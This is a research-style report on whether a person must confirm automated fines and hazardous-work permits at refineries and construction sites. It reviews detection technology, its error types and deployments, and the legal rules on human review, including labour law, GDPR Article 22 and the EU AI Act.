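# Human Verification of Automated Fines and Work Clearances in Safety-Critical Workplaces

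## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop of a fine or a work clearance?

Construction sites, refineries, mines and transport depots depend on two kinds of routine safety decision. A sanction decision penalises a worker or firm for a violation with a fine, penalty points, suspension or dismissal. A clearance decision allows a person to work or a job to start, for example by granting site access, finding a driver fit for duty or issuing a permit for a hazardous job. Supervisors, safety officers and government inspectors used to make both kinds of decision themselves. Cameras, sensors and software now do part of the work and could do all of it on some sites, which has led to debate about whether and when a person should confirm the result.

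The phrase "human in the loop" is usually offered as reassurance, but its meaning varies. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to several fields that used it differently. In aviation the human was there to prevent harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise the consequential act, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. Their own definition is broad and covers anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that people use the phrase to imply safety without examining what the human does, much as firms call their products "green". This objection seems fair, and a narrower definition is more useful for fines and permits, where a human is in the loop when each decision needs a person's approval.

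### One fine and one permit

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a refinery stops production for maintenance. Such shutdowns last from a few days to several months and bring hundreds of contractors onto an already complex site, according to *Designing safe shutdowns and turnarounds for oil and gas* in Fire & Safety Journal Americas. The article also repeats an industry estimate that almost half of work-related accidents in plants happen during maintenance outages. Cameras monitor the refinery's work areas for missing protective equipment, and software checks the permits for hazardous jobs. One morning, a contractor's scaffolder appears on camera without a hard hat. The same morning, a cleaning crew asks to enter an emptied storage tank, where the air may hold too little oxygen, or enough vapour to poison someone or catch fire.

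The first step toward a fine is sensing, in which the camera records the scaffolder. The system then produces a flag, which means that it has probably found a violation or an unmet condition. *AVA-VLM* (2026), a model that examines photographs of building sites, illustrates what a flag contains. It draws a box around the worker and attaches a reason ("The worker in the middle is not wearing a hard hat"). If the whole picture is unclear, it crops to the doubtful area and examines that. The refinery's software then applies a rule, for example that everyone in this zone must wear a hard hat and that a breach costs a set sum. To apply the rule, the software needs the worker's name as well as a picture. Sitemetric, which sells a camera for construction sites, says that it ties every alert to a worker's badge, employer and zone.

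Then a person or a system decides that the breach happened and that the penalty follows. The decision takes effect when a charge appears on the contractor's account and points appear on the scaffolder's site record. The last step is the appeal, which might show that the scaffolder was in a rest shelter where the rule does not apply. This sort of mistake is common if, as *Action Recognition based Industrial Safety Violation Detection* (Reddy and Nagar, 2024) reports, most deployed detectors raise many false alarms because they apply one equipment requirement to every task.

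Clearing a crew to enter the tank follows the same steps. The crew needs a permit to work, a formal authorisation issued for a hazardous job after someone has checked named precautions. The sensing step consists of a gas meter reading and records showing which valves are shut and who has the right training. The software checks these against a list and applies the rule that no one may enter unless the pipes are isolated, the gas test is recent and within limits, and an attendant stands at the opening. The decision is to clear or refuse entry, and a clearance takes effect when the first person climbs in.

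*ISMS-CR* (2026) describes a digital permit system for an Indian railway workshop, with people making the key decisions. A permittee requests a permit for a category of work such as hot work or confined space entry. The safety officer and the person in charge of the area review the request and sign it digitally, and the system records the gas tester's entry when the job requires one. During the work, the system logs environment readings and supervision notes, and the safety officer can suspend or revoke the permit.

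If the refinery refuses to let a crew enter a tank, the crew can ask the permit issuer to look again. But nobody appeals a clearance, because the people with the most reason to contest it are inside the tank and believe the air is safe.

### Who fines whom

The word "fine" is used loosely, but strictly it means a penalty imposed by a public authority. Gross (2026) reported in *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations* that the state had penalised Marathon for failing to train all its replacement workers properly. Authorities also issue fines for smaller matters. According to The Standard's *Thermal drones to sniff out illegal smokers at construction sites*, Hong Kong's Labour Department issued 39 fixed penalty notices after nearly 1,400 inspections in the early weeks of a ban on smoking at construction sites.

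Most of the money charged for missing hard hats probably never goes to the state. A client can charge its contractor under their contract, and an employer can deduct money from a worker's pay where the law allows it. A contractor can also pass a client's charge on to the worker, as when a refinery bills a scaffolding firm and the firm recovers the sum from the scaffolder. In the running example, the fine is the refinery's charge to the contractor, and the scaffolder personally receives penalty points.

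These relationships affect any scheme that relies on appeals to catch mistakes. A contractor who hopes for work at the next shutdown may well pay a doubtful charge to avoid disputing it with the client. The scaffolder has even less leverage and may never see the footage.

### Alerting, recommending, deciding

How much a person has to confirm depends on how many steps the software completes by itself. Some systems only alert people. BIC Magazine's *AI advances take safety to new heights* reports that ExxonMobil uses computer vision on live refinery footage to alert staff to potential hazards or behaviours. Hong Kong's inspectorate is testing drones that, as officials describe the plan, would also go no further than an alert. The Standard reports that AI would confirm suspected smoking from the air and alert a ground team, which would enter the site to follow up. Sitemetric says that a monitoring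 team verifies each of its system's alerts before notifying officers on the site.

A system that recommends goes further and proposes what to do. *PermitGPT* (2026) uses the description of a municipal construction project to identify likely hazards, permit needs and community impacts, which inspectors or municipal staff can review and refine. These are building permits, not permits to work like the tank crew's. At the refinery, a recommendation might read "refuse entry, gas test out of date", and the safety officer would press a button to accept or reject it.

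A system that decides, rather than alerts, produces the effect itself. *Chemist Eye* (2025), a safety monitor for automated laboratories, freezes the mobile robots when it detects missing protective equipment, plays spoken warnings and starts a ten-minute countdown, which the laboratory can adjust. If the equipment is still missing when the countdown ends, the system messages the relevant staff. The software therefore decides what the robots do but only issues alerts about the person. A refinery could do the same by locking a turnstile automatically but leaving fines to a supervisor.

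On a busy shift, it is hard to keep the software's recommendation separate from the person's decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide the process into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A prediction must be accurate and fair, and a recommendation must rest on proper grounds. They ask whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised "a judgement or a reflex" in deciding, and whether whoever executed the decision had authority and anyone can undo the result. In their worked example, about lending, a reviewer faces about three hundred proposals a day. If the refinery's supervisor accepts every proposed fine with a tap, the software is in practice deciding the fines it is only supposed to recommend.

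This danger is called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking or to miss what the system did not report. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem among users of AI agents, who approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them.

### Where a person can stand

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the most useful account of the loop, defining it by a person's causal role rather than their position. A person is in the loop if no decision can be issued without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while they monitor it and can intervene. In practice, the difference shows when the person does nothing. If a supervisor is off sick, the fines pile up unissued if the supervisor was in the loop, but still go out if the supervisor was on it.

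If a fine is issued automatically at midnight unless the supervisor cancels it, the supervisor is on the loop rather than in it, even if they read every case. Baum and Laux regard the step from an approval requirement to a veto window as a change in kind, although it is only one more increment on the standard scale of automation levels. A compulsory sign-off keeps the supervisor in the loop, however routine it is. Delay alone does not take a person out of the loop. If the refinery holds its fines until a batch review on Friday, the reviewer can still stop any of them before it takes effect.

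Darapaneni and colleagues describe a person over the loop, further removed from individual cases, who sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate. At the refinery this is the manager who decides which zones require hard hats and how confident the software must be before it flags a violation, and who checks a sample of last month's fines to see how many were right. Baum and Laux would count the same manager as on the loop, because the manager acts in advance or after the fact, but the difference is mostly one of labels. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates this systemic oversight from real-time oversight, in which a person halts or overrides a single output before harm occurs. Systemic oversight can make next month's fines more accurate, but it doesn't help the scaffolder whom the refinery fined on Tuesday unless somebody also reopens that case.

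The person who hears appeals is usually the one who reopens a case. That person acts on a single decision after it has taken effect, and normally only because someone complained.

One person can hold several of these roles. The safety officer in *ISMS-CR* is in the loop when signing the permit and on the loop once work has started, with the power to revoke the permit. Baum and Laux see a risk in combining roles, since someone who helps run a process may lack the detachment to oversee it.

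They also argue that someone who must approve every case, and clicks "approve" without judgement, provides no oversight, whereas a well-prepared monitor with real power to intervene might. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that the overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do it. A control-room operator who sees the tank permit on a screen, but has no gas reading and no authority to stop the crew, has neither.

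The argument for relying on a human monitor is stronger for fines than for tank entry, because a monitor has to intervene before the harm occurs. A charge can sit on an account for weeks while someone looks into it, but bad air in a tank can overcome a person in minutes.

### Four ways to be wrong

The automated steps can go wrong in four ways, and the people harmed by a mistake could not always have caught it.

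| Error | At the refinery | Who bears it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flag | The camera system reports a violation where there was none | The scaffolder and the contractor, if a penalty follows | Usually: the refinery returns the money and deletes the points |
| Missed violation | A worker without a hard hat passes unflagged | That worker, and sometimes others nearby | Yes, if someone notices before an accident |
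| Wrongful clearance | The crew enters a tank that is not safe | The crew, and anyone who goes in to rescue them | Only until someone comes to harm |
| Wrongful refusal | A safe tank stays shut | The contractor and the refinery, in lost hours | Mostly: the crew enters later, but the time is gone |

Wrongful sanctions can usually be reversed, but severe ones are harder to reverse than small ones. A refund settles a wrongful charge. If the refinery suspends the scaffolder over a false flag, however, and the appeal succeeds after a three-week shutdown has ended, the scaffolder gets back a clean record but has still lost three weeks' work. Even that loss is not comparable to a death in a tank.

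The errors a person can catch depend on where in the process they review decisions. Appeals can reveal false flags and wrongful refusals, because the people harmed by them know about them. A reviewer who approves each proposed fine can stop a false flag from becoming a penalty, but never sees the violations that the camera missed. To find those, someone would have to check unflagged footage or walk the site. By contrast, if every work clearance needs a signature, the signer has a chance to catch each wrongful clearance before it is issued, but may not notice the error.

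The metrics developers use to score these systems can hide the difference between fines and clearances. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real violations that the system flags. *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones* (2026) measures both and also tunes the confidence threshold above which a detection counts. Raising that threshold generally means fewer false flags and more missed violations, which may be acceptable for fines. If the refinery applied the same setting to a check for unmet conditions at the tank, it would get fewer wrongful refusals but more wrongful clearances, which are the more dangerous error. High precision is therefore some evidence that the fines are fair, but very little evidence that the tank is safe.

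Prior verification means that a person confirms an automated decision before it takes effect, rather than reviewing it afterwards. That person is the reviewer, whatever their job title. For hazardous work, safety rules often require a competent person, someone recognised under those rules as having the training, knowledge and authority to make the decision. The refinery can let its software issue the scaffolder's fine and the crew's permit immediately and correct mistakes later, or it can hold either one until a person signs it. Must a qualified person confirm the decision before it takes effect?

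## How do automated systems flag violations and check work permits today?

Before a refinery can fine a scaffolder for not wearing a hard hat, its cameras and software must establish that the person wasn't wearing one, that the rule applied there, and who the person was. They can get any of these wrong. Permit software has a different weakness because it mostly checks information that somebody typed in.

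### From video to a named violation

A detector first searches each video frame for people and equipment, draws a box around each one and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (Sriram, Mokaria and Singh, 2026) describes a research system whose detector covers twelve classes, including hard hats, vests, gloves and cranes. Its confidence threshold is set at only 0.15 so that it misses few violations, and later stages remove the false detections. Such detectors lose accuracy when the light changes, something blocks the view or workers stand close together. *Using Video Analytics to Monitor and Improve the Safety of Workflows* (Chumakov, Strizhak and Kropotova, 2025) lists limited visibility and multiple objects in view as possible causes of false alarms in industrial plants.

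The software then has to match each hat to a worker. Sriram and colleagues' system takes the centre of the hat and checks which worker's box contains it. If the scaffolder stands close to another worker, their boxes can overlap and the system may assign the scaffolder's hat to the other worker. Harnesses are harder to check than hats, because a worker can wear one without clipping it to anything, and the clip may be small or out of sight.

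The next step is to apply the zone rule. *Practical Approaches to Smart Site Safety System (4S) Adoption*, a guide from the Hong Kong Institution of Engineers (HKIE), recommends a warning when a worker comes within 10 metres of a tower crane's lifting zone, an alarm at 7 metres and an emergency response at 3. Exceptions are harder to program than these distances. For example, a rigger may have to stand near a load to guide it. Sriram and colleagues' system requires a hard hat, vest and gloves on every worker, the kind of blanket requirement that Reddy and Nagar blame for false alarms. The scaffolder in the refinery's rest shelter would be flagged at this step even if the detector had worked perfectly.

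Most systems check more than one frame before flagging a violation, since a passing forklift can hide a hat for a second. Sriram and colleagues collect detections over a sliding window and flag any required item that hasn't been seen by the end. This rule treats "not seen" as "not worn", so a worker whose hands stay behind a plank gets the same flag as one with bare hands. Their final stage allows a third answer, "unclear", which seems essential if the result may cost someone money. A longer window would remove more false flags, but it could also miss someone who takes a hat off briefly.

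Identifying the worker matters much more for a fine than for an alert, because a siren warns whoever is there. Tracking software can follow a person through a short gap in the footage but not through a lunch break. After a long gap, Sriram and colleagues' system compares appearances, so it can mistake one worker for another when they wear the same vests and helmets. Because the clip shows a real violation, a reviewer may approve the fine without noticing that it names the wrong person.

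Badges and wearable tags can help identify workers. *ConstructAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) describes a Chinese system that puts a camera on each worker's helmet and attaches the worker's ID to the video. The ID is only reliable if workers don't swap helmets.

The last step is to record the event. For crane zones, HKIE recommends saving video from 15 seconds before an intrusion until 10 seconds after it ends, along with the time, the zone and the detector's confidence. The footage from before the event could decide an appeal, for example by showing that a falling object had just knocked off a worker's hard hat. HKIE also recommends recording false positives, because a site otherwise can't know how often its flags are wrong.

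### Vision-language models as a second check

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in words. HKIE recommends running one after the fast detector, for cases that are ambiguous or high-risk. The model can describe context that a list of detected objects would not convey, such as HKIE's example of a worker leaning over an unprotected edge while lifting materials. It can also draw on the safety regulations and cite the clause that applies.

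Sriram and colleagues prompt the same model three times. The first pass describes the raw video without the detector's output. The second assesses the detector's annotated frames without the notes from the first pass. The third reconciles both sets of notes with the detector's scores, without the video. The separate passes are meant to reduce hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible description that the images don't support.

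The prompts tell the model to act as a "field safety inspector" in the first pass and a "senior safety officer" in the second, but no human takes part in either. A manager who read the log might think that two people had examined the case. If the detector's confidence is at least 0.70, the system flags the violation with an explanatory note even when neither pass reported one.

The evidence that this works is thin. Sriram and colleagues report a 12% improvement in precision, based on their own informal review of 12 videos. Zhang and colleagues' model scored 55.6 out of 100 for how closely it outlined the relevant worker or object, after training on similar material. One language model wrote the descriptions for that test and another checked them, so the score partly reflects agreement between models.

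Speed and cost limit where a site can use these models. *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (2026) reports that commercial models are costly and raise privacy problems, and that large models need a lot of computing power. Zhang and colleagues run small detectors on site and the large model in the cloud. Sriram and colleagues process the footage after the shift ends, which is soon enough to issue a penalty but too late to get someone out from under a load.

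### Accuracy on working sites

Most published accuracy figures come from collections of images. Al-Khiami and ElHadad (2024), in *Enhancing Construction Site Safety Using AI*, trained a detector for helmets, vests and safety shoes on 2,934 images and checked it on another 816. They report a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.92.

These numbers are weaker evidence about fines than they seem. The researchers used the same 816 images to decide when to stop training, which tends to make the result look better. The precision figure also covers all six of the detector's classes, three of which are items that workers are correctly wearing, so the detector could be very good at finding helmets and noticeably worse at finding bare heads. Even after the detector draws a box on a photograph, it takes several more steps to establish a violation by a named person.

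*건설현장의 스마트 안전장비 성능과 도입 효과 분석* (2025), a South Korean study, is the nearest thing to an independent field measurement. It examined AI cameras on 13 small and medium-sized construction sites that had installed them under a government scheme in 2023. The cameras exceeded the required 90% for detecting fires and missing helmets but fell short for collapsed workers. A missing helmet is more likely to lead to a fine, but failing to detect a collapsed worker could do the most harm, because that person may need help within minutes. Detection accuracy also differs from precision, the share of alerts that are correct, which an employer needs to know before fining people.

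The same study found an accident rate of 0.0% on the equipped sites, against an average of 0.461% on small sites. The study describes its sample as limited. At the average rate, you would expect only one accident for every 200 or more workers, so the absence of accidents on 13 small sites is weak evidence that the cameras prevented any.

HKIE suggests that pilot projects aim for at least 90% accuracy and fewer than 5% false alarms. These figures are targets, not measurements of how well Hong Kong's cameras perform. "False alarm rate" can also mean either the share of flags that are wrong or the share of compliant workers who get flagged, and the two can be very different when violations are rare.

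### What permit software can check

An electronic permit replaces a paper form with a sequence of fields and signatures. DNV's *A complete guide to permit to work (PTW) systems* describes the company's own product, which follows much the same steps of request, review and approval as the Indian railway workshop's system. The software can link the permit to risk assessments and to isolations, the steps that cut equipment off from energy or hazardous substances. DNV claims better compliance and efficiency but gives no performance figures.

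HKIE's recommended version requires a pass, fail or not-applicable entry for every precaution. For confined spaces, it adds the name of the competent person, the ventilation status, a gas test certificate and confirmation that a rescue team is standing by. The checks at the refinery's tank would divide roughly as follows.

| Condition for entry | What the software can compare | What someone must establish at the tank |
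|---|---|---|
| Training | Certificates and their expiry dates | Whether the people at the opening are the ones named |
| Isolation | An entry that certain valves are shut and locked | Whether they are the right valves, and whether any of them leaks |
| Safe air | The time and values of the gas test | Whether the tester sampled the whole tank, including the bottom |
| No conflicting job | The places and times on other permits | Whether a nearby job has overrun or moved |
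| Rescue | A tick beside "standby confirmed" | Whether the team is there with its equipment |

The software is more reliable for refusing work than for clearing it. If the gas certificate is missing or the training has expired, the software can safely hold the job. HKIE recommends this for training, with the permit staying inactive until the worker has completed the required course. Sometimes the office will have forgotten to upload the record of a completed course, but that only delays the job. A complete file is much weaker evidence that the job is safe, because every entry can be in order even when someone has shut the wrong valve.

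Live sensors give a more current record of the air in a tank than a certificate issued earlier in the morning. HKIE recommends continuous measurement in confined spaces, with an early warning when oxygen falls below 19.8% and an alarm and immediate suspension of work below 19.5%. However, a sensor measures only the air around it, and one that has drifted out of calibration can give a normal reading in unsafe air.

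Under HKIE's procedure, the software sends a high-priority alert if a permit's scheduled time runs out and nobody has applied to close it. Someone must then go and check that the workers have left, because the records alone cannot confirm it.

### What people do in current deployments

Hong Kong has gone furthest in making such systems compulsory. According to the Digital Policy Office's *Smart Site Safety System*, public works contracts above HK$30 million have had to use the city's package of cameras, sensors and digital permits since February 2023. In July 2024, private building projects above the same value came under a narrower rule, which HKIE describes as covering alerts for mobile machinery and tower cranes. From July 2025, the Buildings Department extended that rule to all types of building work involving such machines, including demolition and foundations, according to 李's *中小型企業應用「安全智慧工地」系統*.

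About 80% of the city's construction sites now have the package, according to RTHK's *Hong Kong to enforce smart safety systems on sites* (2026). The development secretary, Bernadette Linn, largely credits it with a fall of roughly 20% in accident rates between 2023 and 2025. But the industry had recorded 15 fatal accidents by late August 2026, as many as in all of 2025. The head of the Construction Industry Council, Thomas Ho, attributed all 15 to a culture of rushing. These figures don't separate the technology's effect from other causes.

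HKIE recommends running AI video systems in "assist-not-autostop" mode. The software provides information and recommendations, but only authorised safety officers can order work to stop or begin disciplinary action. The platform logs the officer's decision next to the AI's recommendation, so a site could later count how often officers disagreed with it.

Singapore requires cameras more widely than it requires AI. The Ministry of Manpower's *Video surveillance system (VSS) for construction sector* requires cameras from June 2024 at every construction site with a contract value of at least S$5 million. It lists their purposes as surveillance, identifying risks, helping investigations and deterring unsafe behaviour. The Straits Times reported that the housing board also told its contractors to adopt AI video systems, including contractors on 30 projects tendered before 2023. The contractors'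 association SCAL presents AI video and electronic permits as aids to supervisors, with the cameras alerting them to workers near an open edge.

South Korea has mostly used subsidies. A 2021 change to its construction technology law allowed the state to support such equipment. 정, 박 and colleagues (2024) report that a scheme for small sites began in 2022 and brought intelligent cameras and other devices to about 100 of them. Seoul's city government also announced a pilot on 50 private sites. According to Lim's *AI Monitors Hazardous Situations in Private Construction Sites in Real-Time*, the AI in that pilot detects a danger and alerts the site manager, who acts on it.

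Zhang and colleagues report that the software in ConstructAI recorded 929 violations involving 168 workers on projects in Suzhou, Shenzhen and Changzhou. The software sends notices to workers' helmet displays or phones without waiting for a person. These notices demand a correction, not a payment. The software also assigns each case to a responsible manager and tracks it until new video or photographs show that the problem is fixed.

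The developers claim that the share of violations corrected rose from 2.3% to 75.8% and that repeat violations fell by 45%. They provide no independent measurement, and the numbers are hard to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues first present the 929 violations as the system's own output, then use the same number as the total under traditional inspection, with 1,200 after deployment. They attribute the increase to better coverage, but false flags would also raise the count, and they publish no precision figure from the sites. They also report 5.7 incidents per 1,000 worker-hours before deployment. That would be about eleven a year for each full-time worker, so either "incident" includes very minor events or the unit is wrong.

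Setevaya Kompaniya, a Russian electricity grid company, plans to use AI to select video for human review. Its crews wear chest cameras during hazardous work, and one large branch collects more than 2,000 hours of footage a year, which would take one person roughly a working year to watch, according to CNews' *«Сетевая компания» внедряет ИИ для проверки защиты электротехнического персонала*. The software is meant to mark possible violations, and a specialist then views only those moments and decides before any consequence follows. Nobody would see violations that the software fails to mark. When CNews described the project, the company had tested only a prototype for helmets and planned a pilot for July 2026.

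The Moscow region's system has run for longer. 360.ru's *ИИ за три года выявил более 2 тысяч нарушений на стройплощадках Подмосковья* reports that it analyses images from 205 cameras on building sites and recognises 22 kinds of violation. It found over 2,000 violations in three years, or about three per camera per year. The most frequent were a month without progress and five days without workers or machinery on site, so much of its work is checking whether developers are on schedule. When the system finds a problem, it creates a task for someone to resolve. The regional ministry says this has removed the need to watch the cameras manually, but that doesn't show that the flags were right.

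Russia's national labour inspectorate intends to use AI and drones from 2027, starting with construction. Its head, Mikhail Ivankov, said that AI could quickly pass on information about possible violations and find patterns in employers' behaviour, and that the first tests were under way (Петров, 2026, *Роструд начнет применять ИИ и беспилотники для охраны труда с 2027 года*). In his reported remarks, Ivankov did not say whether an inspector would have to confirm a finding before the employer faced a penalty.

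### Automatic fines and locked gates

None of these operators describes turning a camera flag into a fine without human involvement. The automatic consequences are alarms, messages and tasks. Traffic cameras have a longer record of automated penalties, but they have the advantage of being able to identify vehicles by their number plates.

Machines act by themselves where the danger is immediate. For the most serious crane alerts, HKIE recommends halting the crane's motion where feasible. This is in tension with "assist-not-autostop", but it is easy to defend because a false alarm interrupts lifting for only a few minutes, provided the crane can stop safely, while waiting for a safety officer could lead to a death.

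Electronic locks come closest to automated clearance. HKIE illustrates them on a lift shaft and an electrical box, and recommends that a lock on a confined space open only with an active permit and a gas reading within the safe range. If either condition fails, the lock stays shut automatically. People still sign the permit, but they do so before the crew arrives, so the sensor provides the last check at the door. If the sensor has drifted, the lock can open for a crew with an active permit even when the gas level is unsafe.

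## Does the law require a person before a worker or a firm is penalised?

The law restricts penalties on named workers more than charges to companies. Some countries forbid employers to fine workers at all, and others require that a person make serious disciplinary decisions, or at least hear the worker's case afterwards. A refinery that bills a scaffolding firm for a missing hard hat faces few such rules, because the charge falls under a contract between two businesses.

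### Can an employer fine a worker?

French law bans employers from fining workers, whether or not a person approves the fine. French Business Law's *Article L1331-2 of the French Labour Code* translates the rule as "Fines or other financial penalties are prohibited". Any clause to the contrary counts as unwritten, so a €50 charge for every missing hard hat would have no effect even if a scaffolder signed a contract accepting it. An employer who fines a worker risks a fine of €3,750, according to SNJ-CGT's *Droit disciplinaire* (2023), a guide by a French journalists' union.

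French employers can still warn, suspend, transfer, demote or dismiss a worker. According to the government guide *Disciplinary sanctions of a private sector employee* (Service-Public, 2023), before a heavy sanction such as a suspension or dismissal, the employer must summon the worker to an interview, give its reasons and listen to the worker's explanation. It must then wait at least two working days before sending a written decision with reasons. This makes it practically impossible to suspend someone automatically. If the camera flagged the scaffolder in a rest shelter, the scaffolder could explain this before losing any pay. A warning needs written reasons but no interview, so the procedure offers much less protection against a warning letter that software writes and sends.

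French employers also have only two months from learning of a breach to start proceedings. It isn't clear whether this period starts when the software logs a flag or when a manager first opens it, so a cautious employer would count from the flag. If a company has internal rules, it can use only the penalties listed in them, so a points scheme for hard hats would have to be in the rules before any points could be added automatically.

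Russian law is nearly as strict about wages but gives employers more freedom over bonuses. Article 192 of the Labour Code lets employers warn, reprimand or dismiss workers, and Hellevig, writing for the consultancy Awara, explains that they may not withhold salary as punishment. The Moscow Times' *Imposing Disciplinary Sanctions on Employees* lists the same three sanctions and adds that employers generally may not use others.

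Since 1 September 2025, however, a Russian employer may cut a bonus because of a disciplinary sanction. According to Konsu Group (2025), another consultancy, the employer's bonus rules must provide for the cut, the bonus must be for the period in which the employer imposed the sanction, and the cut may not reduce the worker's monthly pay by more than 20%. A worker due 100,000 roubles in a month, including a 30,000-rouble bonus, could therefore lose at most 20,000.

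A regional labour inspectorate official quoted by abinskiy.ru (2026) says instead that the employer may withhold the bonus only for the month in which the worker broke the rules. The two accounts lead to different results if a camera flags a worker on 30 August and the reprimand follows on 4 September. Konsu Group's version is closer to the wording of the statute. On either account, a flag alone isn't enough, because the employer must impose a formal sanction before cutting a bonus. Article 193 of the Labour Code also requires the employer to ask the worker for a written explanation and allow two working days for a reply.

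In Britain, section 13 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 allows an employer to deduct money from wages if a statute or a written term of the contract authorises it, or if the worker has consented in writing. The consent must come before the conduct it covers, so a scaffolder caught without a hard hat can't validly consent afterwards to a deduction for that breach. But section 13 does not require anyone to confirm the breach before the employer makes the deduction. A worker who disputes the deduction has to go to an employment tribunal, which can order the employer to repay it.

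These differences affect whether a scaffolding firm charged by a refinery can recover the money from the scaffolder. A French firm can't take the money out of wages as a penalty, while a British one may be able to if the employment contract provides for it. The original charge to the firm is harder to challenge in both places. English courts will refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects, but this rule limits the amount of the charge, so a firm could still receive a modest one that nobody had checked.

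### State fines and China's evidence rule

China has an unusually direct rule on how public authorities may use electronic monitoring. Article 41 of its Administrative Penalty Law, in the version that took effect in July 2021, requires a review of the monitoring records before they count as evidence.

Under the article, an authority that uses electronic devices to collect evidence of violations must have a basis in law or administrative regulations. The devices must pass a legal and technical review, meet the relevant standards, stand in reasonable places with clear signs, and have published locations. Each record must be true, clear, complete and accurate. The authority must review the contents and may not base a penalty on a record that it has not reviewed or that fails the review. It must also promptly tell the person or firm about the alleged violation and make it easy for them to look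 up the record and respond.

On a building site, the requirement for a complete record could matter more than the detector's accuracy, because a two-second clip may not show how the hard hat came off.

Article 41 requires the authority to review records but does not explicitly say that a human must look at each one. That is still the natural reading, because Article 42 requires qualified enforcement officers to carry out penalties, and at least two of them unless another law provides otherwise. An authority that used a second AI model to review the output of the first would have a weak case that it had met its duty.

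The rule binds only administrative authorities. It would apply if a Chinese housing bureau fined a developer based on footage from site cameras, but not when a contractor's own software, such as ConstructAI, prompts workers to put their helmets back on.

### GDPR Article 22 and the supervisor who signs everything

A broader EU rule applies to both employers and public bodies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a ban in principle, so it protects workers even if they never object.

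The ban on solely automated decisions does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but European states are free to pass such a law for automatic fines.

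Employers will struggle to use the other exceptions. A worker who fears losing the job can't easily refuse consent, and it is hard to argue that automation is necessary when a supervisor could watch the clip in a minute. Article 22 also restricts systems that identify workers by their faces. It allows solely automated decisions based on such sensitive data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest in law.

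The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so Article 22 does not cover the charge to the scaffolding firm for the missing hard hat at the refinery. It applies to the scaffolder's penalty points only if their effect is serious enough. A single point that lapses at the end of the shutdown might not qualify, but points that add up to a site ban almost certainly would. Even modest sums can qualify. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to the ride-hailing company Ola, whose software made deductions from drivers' earnings without human involvement.

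A supervisor's signature does not necessarily exempt the points from the ban. European regulators have long held that the person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must actually consider it.

The SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) makes it harder still to rely on a routine signature. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score estimating how likely an applicant was to repay a loan, and the bank refused the loan. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court rejected a narrower reading under which only the bank had made a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumers with low scores a loan in almost all cases.

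The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't use Article 22 against SCHUFA, and the bank would generally be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

Suppose an outside company analyses the refinery's video and sends flags naming workers, and the supervisor signs every one. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the flag could already be the decision, and the outside company could be responsible for it under Article 22. The comparison is inexact because a credit score predicts behaviour, while a flag reports something a worker has supposedly done. The Court's wording about contracts also suits a dismissal better than a penalty point. If the refinery runs the software itself, SCHUFA adds less because there is no outside supplier, and the case depends on whether the supervisor decided anything.

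A supervisor who approves every flag may still be reviewing each one properly. If 97% of flags are correct, a careful reviewer should approve about 97 in every 100. If a supervisor with 60 flags opens each clip, checks the zone and the worker's name, and approves all 60, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. If the supervisor approves all 60 in two minutes, or two seconds each, the refinery would find it very hard to show that a person had made those decisions.

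### Britain's move to review afterwards

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR. They define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which is close to how European regulators already understood the term.

The main change is that an organisation in Britain may now make most significant decisions about people automatically, provided that it tells them about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British refinery could therefore put points on the scaffolder's record at midnight and offer a review in the morning, while a refinery in the EU would normally need a person to decide before the points were added.

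If the supervisor signs without looking, the points count as solely automated under both regimes. The EU refinery has then probably broken the law by issuing them, while the British one has broken it only if it failed to provide the safeguards.

Britain keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. A refinery that recognised the scaffolder by face would need explicit consent. Without it, the refinery would have to show a substantial public interest, and also that the decision was either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If the refinery identified the scaffolder by badge instead, this rule would not apply, and the scaffolder would have to rely on an appeal.

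### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and an employer must inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

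Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. A supervisor on the loop, who watches a dashboard and can cancel penalties, might satisfy both, but this arrangement could breach Article 22 of the GDPR if penalties take effect before the supervisor has considered them.

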